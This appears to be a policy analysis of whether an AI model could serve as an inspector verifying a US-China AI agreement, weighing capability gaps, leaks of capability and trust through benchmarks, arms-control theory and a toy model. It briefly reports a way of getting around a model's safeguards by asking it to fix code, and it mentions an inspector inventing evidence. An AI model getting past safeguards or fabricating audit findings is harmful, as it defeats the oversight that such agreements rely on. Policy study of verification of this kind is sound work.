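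Keeping the results confidential works better in some other industries. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who has studied nuclear power and aviation, told the research fellowship program AI2050 that companies in those industries want to share incident reports and safety data in closed settings, where other companies can pressure poor performers out of public view. These companies mainly fear a bad reputation. In an AI inspection, the leader would mainly fear the rival taking part in it, so keeping the public out would not help much.

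Sheehan warns against withholding everything, because leaders in both countries will assume the other is racing ahead recklessly if they know nothing about its testing. He would accept some transfer to avoid this, and suggests that the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that makes models 25% safer and 2% more capable. Those figures are illustrative, and nobody has worked out comparable ones for an inspector's findings. A count of the chips in a building would probably meet his standard easily, but a detailed account of how the leader's best model learned to find software flaws probably would not, even if it proved a violation.

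## How far apart the parties are and what a transfer would add

The lagging party gains more from a shared inspector the further behind it is. Estimates published in 2026 of the gap between the United States and China range from about 3% to about eight months, mostly because they measure different things.

### The gap in months and points

An evaluator can express the gap in months by counting back to the last date when the best American model was no better than the current best Chinese one. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to December 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

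In a newer comparison of open-weight models (whose developers publish the weights) and closed ones, from May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model lagged the best model overall by four months on average. The best open models in the data were Chinese. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the highest-scoring open model and found the last date on which the best model then available was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. Under a stricter rule, which required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag was six months. The gap in points averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, so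 points don't convert to months at a fixed rate.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, some of which developers have never seen. In May 2026, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which makes the lag six months. According to NDTV, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) puts the same two Chinese models four to seven months behind, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

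Moonshot has since released two stronger models, Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranks the model fourth, with a score of 55 on the testing firm's Intelligence Index, which is made up of ten evaluations. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) reported in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that, in the firm's judgement, publishing the model's weights would cut the gap between the best open and closed models from 12 points to 3. But by 4 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points because American companies had released stronger ones, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The gap changes in jumps, so if the parties set an inspector's strength by one month's figure, it might be badly wrong six weeks later.

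Percentages make the gap look smaller. Business Today (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index, which called the gap "effectively closed" and put the American lead at 2.7% in March. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% in October. These percentages are of little use for judging what an inspector could transfer, because when most models get more than 90% of the answers right, even a much better model can lead by only a few percent.

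### How the gap changes with the task

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show this clearly. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| Fixing faults in public code (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
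| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Attacking browser software (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | no result | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

American and Chinese models perform almost equally well in mathematics and science. But on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, the best American model scores nearly twice as high as either Chinese model. An inspector that reads research code and logs needs skills closer to those PortBench tests, so the gap relevant to inspection is probably larger than the overall gap.

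Hacking ability is improving so fast that a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what models can do. CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which is only four months older, but Mythos Preview, from April 2026, scored far higher. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap but did not close it, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives total ExploitBench scores of 76.2% for the American leaders and 32.2% for K3.

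A different test gave a different ranking in October. The South Korean newspaper ETNews reported that a DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, came second overall on Artificial Analysis's index of cybersecurity tasks, with a success rate of 57% (박 (2026), in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). So the parties would need to agree on a test before they could assume that China is far behind in hacking or any other field.

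### Unreleased models and real work

Most of these comparisons use models that anyone can buy or download, whereas a strong inspector would mostly examine unreleased ones. If the leader's public models trail its frontier by $d_L$ months and the lagging party's trail its own by $d_F$, then

$$\text{frontier gap} = \text{public gap} + d_L - d_F$$

With a public gap of seven months, the frontier gap would be nine months if the leader delayed release by three months and the lagging party by one. Outsiders rarely know either delay. Epoch AI warns that its figure may be too low because leading companies sometimes hold back their best models. CAISI's table shows one example of the effect. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners, beat GPT-5.5 by only two points on PortBench but by more than 16 on ExploitBench. Chinese companies may also have unreleased models. Anthropic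 noted in May that they seemed to be starting to withhold their best ones.

Benchmarks can also overstate one side's capability. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, probably because their developers work harder to raise scores on public tests. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Kimi K3's results were also mixed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten two leading American models at building web pages and other user interfaces. A week later, the government institutes found that it could not complete the hardest kind of exploit.

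The blogger thezvi argued in *On Kimi K3* that, after correcting for benchmark scores that exceeded its practical performance, K3 was roughly as good as expected for its size, and that its unofficial score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the Chinese trend. An analyst quoted in MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* preferred an American model partly because it cited its sources better and made up fewer facts. Both are judgements rather than measurements, but the second matters here because an inspector that invents evidence would be useless however well it does on exams. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 proposes comparing models by how long a person would take to do the tasks they can finish. That seems a better guide for inspection than exam questions, since an audit is a long task.

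### The leading companies in each country

Companies within a country also differ in capability. In Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published in April, OpenAI's best model scored 60 on the Intelligence Index, Google's and Anthropic's scored 57, Moonshot's and Xiaomi's 54, and DeepSeek's 52. Google and Anthropic were as close to the best Chinese companies as to OpenAI. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro ranked above Meta's Muse Wonder and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). A country can therefore lead while some of its companies are behind the other country's best.

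Here too, which model leads depends on the task. GPT-5.5 led Opus 4.8 by 17 points on PortBench, almost as large a lead as Opus 4.8 had over GLM-5.2, but Opus 4.8 was better at fixing faults in public code. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were about level on most of CAISI's tests. Kimi K3 then overtook GLM-5.2 in hacking, completing an average of 17 steps of the simulated attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2. As early as November 2025, CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies at their country's frontier.

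If OpenAI supplied an inspector for an agreement that also covered its American competitors, those competitors might gain from it as well. The gain for a company close behind OpenAI would be small on average, but could be large in the field where that company was weakest. If the Chinese government received the inspector, it could pass it to whichever company would benefit most.

### A head start that runs out

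The lagging party would eventually have reached the inspector's level without help. Suppose the public and private gaps are both eight months, and a sound audit needs an inspector no more than four months behind the leader. The inspector must then be at least four months ahead of the lagging party's best model. If the lagging party takes a copy with a four-month lead and its own research continues at the same speed, that lead shrinks to two months after two months, and the copy is no use after four.

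For a head start of $a$ months, the copy is ahead by $a/2$ on average for $a$ months, so its total value grows roughly with

$$\frac{a^2}{2}$$

A four-month head start scores 8 on this measure and an eight-month one scores 32. Doubling the head start quadruples its value because the copy is further ahead and stays ahead for longer. An error of a few months in estimating the gap could therefore make a harmless transfer look dangerous, or a dangerous one look harmless.

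Falling costs also reduce the value of a copy. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the same performance costs about 5.5 times less after eight months. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell much faster than the average, dropping 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. A state that took a copy of the inspector's weights might soon prefer a newer model that did the same work on far fewer chips.

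However, this decline is in the cost of using a model. Somebody still has to train the cheaper one, and the lagging party can run it only if a domestic or open-weight developer has trained it. The decline therefore shows that a copied model soon costs more to use than newer models of equal capability, but not that the lagging party could have built an equally good one by a certain date.

### Too few chips to use it

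The lagging party might not have enough chips to exploit a strong model. Anthropic cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu combined. A party with a tenth of the chips can run a tenth as many copies, so it could do much less automated research even with an identical model.

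A modern inspector may also be bigger than Llama 3.1 405B, the model in the earlier example, where 16,000 chips could run a thousand copies. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). An inspector that large would need about seven times as much memory per copy, so the same chips could hold only about 145 copies.

Chinese companies have made up some of the shortfall by renting chips abroad. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in The Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation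 crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A week after the rule took effect, Ahmed (2026) put the possible lag at up to nine months in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

A shortage of chips can also make the transfer more valuable, because it slows the lagging party's own progress, so a copied model would stay ahead for longer. A finished model also contains the results of computing that the lagging party could not do itself. Epoch AI roughly estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly seven times its estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A state with few chips would therefore save more computing by receiving the weights than a state with many, even though it could run fewer copies. If it received only answers through an interface, the inspector would run on someone else's chips, leaving the state's own chips free for other work.

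### Gains that last

Part of the head start lasts if the inspector speeds up the lagging party's research. Suppose that party's laboratories make 30% more progress a month with the inspector than with their own models. If that holds for eight months, they gain 2.4 months of progress, which they keep after the inspector is out of date. If the advantage fades steadily as their own models improve, they gain about half as much. They may also use the better models they build to speed up their research further.

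Anthropic argues that computing power works in a similar way. A company with more of it can run more experiments, find more improvements to its algorithms, and use the resulting models to help build the next ones. Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. With a 24-month lead, an inspector four months behind the leader would be 20 months ahead of China. By the simple measure above, a copy of that inspector would be worth 25 times as much as a copy of one with a four-month head start, before counting faster research.

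The same argument suggests a limit to what a transfer would add. If experiments need chips, a laboratory with few chips will have to wait to test its good ideas. The inspector would then help mainly by choosing better experiments, which saves chips, and less by producing more ideas.

Jeffrey Ding doubts that new capabilities spread quickly. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he argues that general-purpose technologies have taken decades to change economies and armies, and that the share of businesses using cloud computing in China is half that in the United States. He also points to a three-engineer OpenAI team that had AI write all the code for a product and, for a time, spent every Friday cleaning up that code. If he is right, a model that was a few months better would do little for China's economy or military before it became obsolete. His evidence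 is less reassuring about the AI laboratories themselves, which are small, already organized around these tools, and best placed to use an inspector for research.

### If rivals can steal it anyway

A transfer adds nothing if the lagging party has already stolen what it would receive. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) uses this argument to support what it calls whole-lab inspection, in which the United States and China would send human inspectors into each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access, could question employees, and could read but not change company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already save most of these records, so the proposal needs no new technology.

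The inspectors would first check the jobs that use the most computing power for forbidden research. They could limit how long AI agents work alone, stop agents from starting training runs, or allow training only in approved subjects. To find hidden projects, the two governments would compare chip manufacturers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, and check satellite images and electricity use.

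Such access would expose nearly all of a company's know-how, but AI Frontiers argues that this would change little. Employees already move between companies and publish their research, and companies discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. A foreign state can also bribe or threaten employees, hack the company, or tamper with equipment before delivery. AI Frontiers argues that a country that raced ahead would soon lose its secrets and its rival would catch up in algorithms, whatever the treaty said.

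There is good evidence that AI laboratories leak secrets. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) describes 38 ways to attack a company's model weights and concludes that protecting them against the most capable states would take much more investment. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. In January 2026, a US jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage for China's benefit and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centers. Invited users have also leaked material. After Meta gave selected researchers the weights of its first Llama model in 2023, someone posted them online within about a week.

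An inspection could still reveal much more than the thefts in these cases did. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, and the Google files mostly concerned hardware. A thief takes whatever is within reach and has to guess whether it is complete, current or genuine, whereas an inspector would see everything, month after month, and could ask the people who wrote it to explain it. Known thefts are also a poor guide to the total, since nobody reports the ones that go unnoticed. Still, if Chinese companies could easily obtain the leader's weights, they would have had less reason to collect answers from its models through thousands of fraudulent accounts. This is only weak evidence against larger undetected thefts, because their government may have stolen more than it shares with them.

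The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, but extraction works only on the models that companies sell.

AI Frontiers' argument is most convincing for general ideas, which spread through conversation and are hard to keep secret for long. It is weaker for complete training records, and weaker still for weights, which a company can guard on a few machines. Whole-lab inspection also relies on AI, although it is described as a low-tech method. Humans could not read all the logs, so AI Frontiers suggests that inspectors might direct the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, to search the logs for violations. If the agents ran on the leader's best unreleased model, the rival's inspectors would give it instructions and read its answers every day.

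## The highest inspector level each party will accept

Each party has a maximum acceptable level, which is the level of the strongest inspector it will agree to share or let into its own laboratories. The leader's maximum depends mostly on how much capability it can tolerate handing over. The lagging party's maximum depends mostly on how strong an inspector it can check before relying on it. If either maximum is below the minimum level for a sound audit, no inspector can be both strong enough and acceptable to both parties, even when both want the agreement.

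### Why states refuse inspections

States faced a simpler version of this problem long before AI. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals keep paying for arms races when they could agree to stop and share the savings. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could prove its good behavior by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time. But those inspectors would also learn things that have nothing to do with cheating. Someone checking a base for banned missiles, for example, also sees how the base is defended. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off.

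In their model, a monitor watches a host that might arm in secret. In each period the two states divide something worth 1, and both count the next period's value at a fraction $\delta$ of this one's. Trying to arm costs the host $q$ and succeeds with probability $\lambda$. If the attempt fails, the monitor still notices it with probability $\tau$. An agreement deters cheating if

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; \delta\lambda\,(W - V) - q$$

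$S$ is what the two states together gain by keeping the agreement, which the monitor can offer the host as a reward. $W$ is the host's payoff once it has the new arms, and $V$ is its payoff if the agreement collapses. The left side is the reward that a cheating host can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. With the invented values $\delta = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.2$, $q = 0.3$, $S = 1$ and $W - V = 5$, the monitor has to notice at least 58% of failed attempts. That figure rises to 83% if $W - V$ is 6.

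The host could allow enough inspection to reach either figure, but openness also improves the monitor's prospects in a war or an arms race. Beyond some point, the monitor would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep the agreement. The host foresees this and refuses to open up that far. An agreement with inspections is therefore possible only if the openness needed to deter cheating is less than the level at which the monitor would exploit it. If openness did not help the monitor in this way, an agreement would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

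Iraq is a striking example. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors looking for banned weapons needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide a weapons program. They also needed to question the Special Security Office, which concealed such programs. But Saddam lived in the palaces, the same office protected him, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

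Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can easily see it. They could not agree on limits for aircraft, because a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and only inspectors could have kept track. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would reveal how few weapons it had, which the minister in charge of the navy called the "bareness of the cupboard". A lagging party in AI might have the same reason to keep inspectors out, if its unreleased models are weaker than its rival believes.

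The trade-off is worst when the activity being limited is hard to see and shares a building with other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning it into weapons. Producing the material takes a few large, slow plants, but a state could quickly do the small amount of work needed to turn it into weapons at any of many military bases. In AI, counting chips is more like checking the plants, and judging research is more like searching the bases. The trade-off may be even worse for judging research, because the leader's best methods are in the same files that the inspector has to read. Limits on AI also face a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, discuss for technology in general, which is that states want to restrict its military uses without losing the valuable civilian ones.

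Negotiators have sometimes eased the trade-off. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on medium-range nuclear missiles, then decided it could not accept them itself. In the second round of talks, it proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. The Soviet Union could have hidden some violations from this system, but both countries judged it good enough and signed the treaty in 1987.

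Unlike a missile sensor, a shared AI inspector could also transfer its own capabilities to the less advanced rival, which gives the more advanced party a second reason to keep the inspector weak.

How much the leader minds the transfer depends on whether it cares about its own gains or about its lead, a question political scientists debated around 1990. Joseph Grieco held that states value an agreement less when their partner gains more from it than they do. He wrote the value of an agreement as $U = x - s(y - x)$, where $x$ is the state's own payoff, $y$ is its partner's and $s$ is its sensitivity to the difference. If an agreement is worth 3 to the leader and 5 to the lagging party, a leader with $s = 1$ values it at 1 and signs, while one with $s = 2$ values it at −1 and refuses. Duncan Snidal replied that this concern is strongest between two states and weakens quickly as more take part.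 Robert Powell argued that states worry about relative gains when a rival could turn them into a military advantage, and that they can cooperate if the losses from war would outweigh the gains. Neither reply is very reassuring about AI, since two countries dominate the field and a few months of progress in hacking has obvious military value. But Powell's argument suggests that the leader would tolerate more transfer in skills with less military value.

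### A simple model

The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. It measures capability in months of progress. $F$ is the level of the leader's frontier, $L$ is the lagging party's, and $I$ is the inspector's. Four other quantities set the limits:

- $g$ is the largest workable gap between the leader's best system and its auditor.
- $t$ is the largest transfer that the leader will tolerate.
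- $k$ is the leak fraction, the share of the inspector's advantage that the lagging party actually gains.
- $c$ is how far above its own level the lagging party can vouch for an inspector, meaning satisfy itself that the inspector is competent and honest.

An inspector is acceptable to both parties and strong enough for the job if

$$I \ge F - g, \qquad k(I - L) \le t, \qquad I \le L + c$$

Suppose the lagging party is at level 0 and the leader at 9, so the leader is nine months ahead. For a sound audit, the inspector can be no more than four months behind the leader, so it must be at level 5 or higher. The leader will tolerate a transfer of up to three months. The table shows how the outcome changes with the other two quantities.

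| Leak fraction ($k$) | Lagging party can vouch for ($c$) | Leader accepts up to | Lagging party accepts up to | Levels that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 3 | 6 | none |
| 0.6 | 6 months | 5 | 6 | 5 only |
| 0.5 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 0.25 | 6 months | 12 | 6 | 5 to 6 |
| 0 | 4 months | any level | 4 | none |

A leak fraction of 1 means the lagging party gains the inspector's whole advantage, for instance by receiving its weights. The leader then refuses to share an inspector above level 3, and level 3 is too weak for the audit. Halving the leak doubles the leader's limit to 6 and makes levels 5 to 6 workable. Reducing the leak further does not help, because the lagging party still can't vouch for an inspector above level 6. If the lagging party can vouch only for inspectors up to four months above its own level, no inspector works, even if nothing leaks.

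Together, the three conditions give the widest capability gap at which any inspector will work:

$$F - L \;\le\; g + \min\!\left(\frac{t}{k},\; c\right)$$

In the example, this is seven months with a leak fraction of 1 and ten months with a leak fraction of 0.5. Under the formula, better audit tools always help because they increase $g$. Reducing leaks helps only if the leader's limit is the lower one, and better ways of checking the inspector help only if the lagging party's is. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements concentrate on protecting secrets, which is the wrong priority if the obstacle is that the lagging party can't tell whether the inspector is honest.

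None of these quantities is fixed. Experiments have only begun to show how large a gap an auditor can handle, and $k$ would depend on the kind of access and on how hard the lagging party tried to learn from it. The tolerance $t$ depends partly on bargaining. A leader that feared losing control of its own systems might gladly accept a transfer of six months in return for a limit it could trust its rival to keep.

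### Inspecting the lagging party, and sealing the inspector

A weaker inspector can audit the lagging party's systems. If $g$ is again four months, any inspector at level −4 or above is strong enough. An inspector at level 0 gives the lagging party no capability it lacks, and the lagging party can compare it with equally good models of its own. A level-0 inspector could also audit a secret system three months better than anything the lagging party had declared.

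The parties could therefore use a weak inspector for the lagging party's research and a strong one for the leader's. The weak one might be an open model or an old model from the leader. This would solve only the politically easier half of the problem, because the leader could start verifying its rival's research years before the rival could verify the leader's. A lagging party that agreed to this would be opening its own laboratories while taking the leader's word for what happened in the more dangerous ones. It might demand something in exchange, such as strict limits on the leader's chips, which inspectors can check without a strong AI system.

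Sealed use, in which the parties receive only agreed findings and cannot copy or freely question the inspector, lowers the leak fraction $k$. It also tends to lower $c$, because the lagging party has fewer ways to test what it is relying on. Suppose the parties start with $k = 1$ and $c = 6$, and sealing cuts $k$ to 0.5 and $c$ to 4. The highest level that both accept rises from 3 to 4, which is still less than the audit needs. If $c$ falls only to 5, both accept an inspector at level 5, which is enough for the audit.

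So it matters how much the lagging party can check before the parties seal the inspector, and how much it can check afterwards without seeing inside. Detailed evidence makes a finding easier to believe, but showing it to the lagging party raises $k$ again. A joint committee that reads the evidence on the leader's premises might provide most of the benefit while raising $k$ less.

### More parties and a changing gap

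With more than two parties, the weakest one that has to trust the inspector determines the highest level that all will accept. For example, if a country at level −6 joined and could also vouch for an inspector six months above its own level, it could check an inspector only up to level 0, far below the level 5 needed to audit the leader. It would have to rely on another country's judgement or accept an agreement that it could not verify.

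A party at level 6 gains no capability from a level-5 inspector and can test it against stronger models of its own. It could even supply the inspector. But the companies close behind the best American developer are mostly American too for now, so China would hardly regard them as neutral.

The middle party might also object to the transfer more than the leader does. If an inspector at level 5 leaked completely, the leader's advantage over the lagging party would fall from nine months to four, and the middle party's would fall from six months to one. In a group of companies, the strongest opposition to a shared inspector could come from the company in second or third place.

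A neutral organization could run the inspections. Coe and Vaynman note that a third party that reported only whether a state was complying would, in principle, avoid the trade-off. In practice, both states have to believe that it will report violations impartially and that the other side has not infiltrated it, as the United States reportedly infiltrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq. A neutral organization can hire its own people, but an AI inspector also requires a near-frontier model, and the likely suppliers all belong to one of the rivals.

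The gap may also change during the agreement. With $k = 0.5$ and $c = 6$, the parties can bridge a gap of ten months. If the gap started at nine months, and the leader made 15 months of progress in a year while the lagging party made 12, the arrangement would stop working after four months. If the gap reached 12 months, the low end of the lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure, the lagging party would have to vouch for an inspector eight months above its own level, and the leak fraction could be no higher than 0.375. At a gap of 24 months, the maximum leak fraction would be 0.15.

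Smaller gaps are much easier to handle. At seven months, which is within the range that evaluators have measured for public models, a level-3 inspector is enough, and the leader in the example would accept it even with a leak fraction of 1. At four months or less, the lagging party could use its own best model. This is a reason to negotiate while the gap is small, though the leader might disagree because it would be giving up the chance of a larger lead.

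### What the United States has allowed

American policy in 2026 suggests that the United States would tolerate very little transfer of capability. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order, received on 12 June, that barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) describes the models as Anthropic's most advanced and the order as unprecedented, and reports that a US official confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

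The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, adds a broader concern about emerging technologies essential to US national security. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after reviewing these concerns (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Anthropic said it planned to start restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026).

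Any country considering an American AI inspector would have to take the order into account, even though it had nothing to do with inspections and Anthropic's account does not suggest that the government was trying to stop a transfer to China. An international inspectorate would employ foreign nationals. If it used an American model through an interface, the US government could cut off all of these employees in one evening, possibly in the middle of an investigation, and leave them without the model for weeks. The lagging party could protect itself by insisting on its own copy of the weights, but that arrangement has the highest leak fraction. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* argues that the order intensified other countries' existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", meaning AI that does not depend on a foreign government's permission.

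The US government has arranged to get access to unreleased models first. In May, the Commerce Department announced agreements that let it evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, and said it had renegotiated earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By August, the government had drawn up an unpublished framework for a 30-day review period. Under the framework, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the models would be kept in secure facilities, only some employees could use them, and detailed logs would show who had done so. The framework is officially voluntary, though Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary "in name only". It was unclear whether any foreign government could count as a "trusted partner" with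 early access. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments among the things the framework might or might not prohibit.

Even Britain has had trouble getting new American models to test. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared them with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter justification: "Because they're American companies". The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relays a British newspaper report that the administration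 had reversed its position by 11 October.

A government that hesitates to let a close ally test its companies' models would presumably set $t$ close to zero for China. If $t$ is zero, the leader accepts an inspector stronger than the lagging party's models only if nothing leaks. But the American restrictions don't show what Washington would accept as part of a good agreement, since China was offering nothing in return. They also changed quickly. The June order lasted 18 days and the September request less than a month. Political instability may even help, since uncertainty caused by leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible between adversaries, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of a 2026 book.

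### What China might accept

China's government does not seem to have said publicly whether it would let a foreign AI system inspect its laboratories, but its general statements suggest that it would be reluctant. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative declared that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, and that anyone supplying AI products to another country should respect its sovereignty and laws. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied there were any. If China is suspicious of a chip, it will be more suspicious of a language model, which is harder to examine and would be reading its most sensitive research.

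Beijing has also been willing to go without useful American technology. AlterNet's *Trump chip deal with China 'a complete own goal'* quotes a Reuters report that Chinese companies, at Beijing's guidance, had not completed purchases of chips that Washington had approved. US rules required the buyers to show that they had adequate security procedures and would not use the chips for military purposes, and an inspector would come with far more conditions than that. But Reuters could not establish exactly why China had changed its mind, so this is only weak evidence that the conditions deterred it.

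Some Chinese commentary treats safety talks as a possible trap. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports a warning from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, that such talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026), an opinion column, recounts a conversation in Beijing about how the United States and the Soviet Union gradually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The columnist's counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one person's remark, but it fits Brookings' *Why Beijing isn't taking the bait with Trump* (2026), which argues that China's leaders care more about their long-term competitive position than about breakthroughs with Trump. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points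 to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026), written after the September summit, concluded that neither government intended to slow down.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to slow AI development on terms that leave it permanently in second place. They say the United States must therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to get an agreement that binds both countries.

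If they are right, the example needs another condition. The lagging party might want the transfer that the leader sees as a leak, and refuse to sign unless it gained at least $d$ months, from the inspector or in some other way. If the inspector were the only source, $d$ were four months, and the leader would tolerate a transfer of at most three, no inspector would be acceptable to both.

The agreement could instead set the same capability limit for both countries and let the lagging party catch up to it. Suppose the leader stops at level 9 and the lagging party continues at one month of progress per month. After five months, the lagging party reaches level 5 on its own, and an inspector at that level gives it no additional capability. The transfer problem lasts only until then, whereas freezing both countries where they stood would preserve it indefinitely. But the leader would eventually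 lose its entire nine-month lead, when it was unwilling to give away more than three months. The parties would also need another form of verification for the first few months, perhaps limits on chips.

A threat to throttle China could make it more willing to sign, because the threat makes failure to agree worse for China. Goldstein and Salib may well be right that some such pressure is necessary. But carrying out the threat would make verification harder. If throttling slowed China's progress, the gap would widen, and a later agreement would need an inspector even further ahead of anything China could check. China would also have more reason to expect the United States to cut off the inspector in the next dispute.

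### What companies allow one another

For companies at the frontier, the inspector's strength is less of a problem. If two companies are two months apart, and an inspector can audit the leader's model while being up to four months behind it, the weaker company's best model is already strong enough to do the audit. The weaker company gains no capability by using a model it already owns. The main risk for these companies is what an inspection would reveal about their training methods, products and plans.

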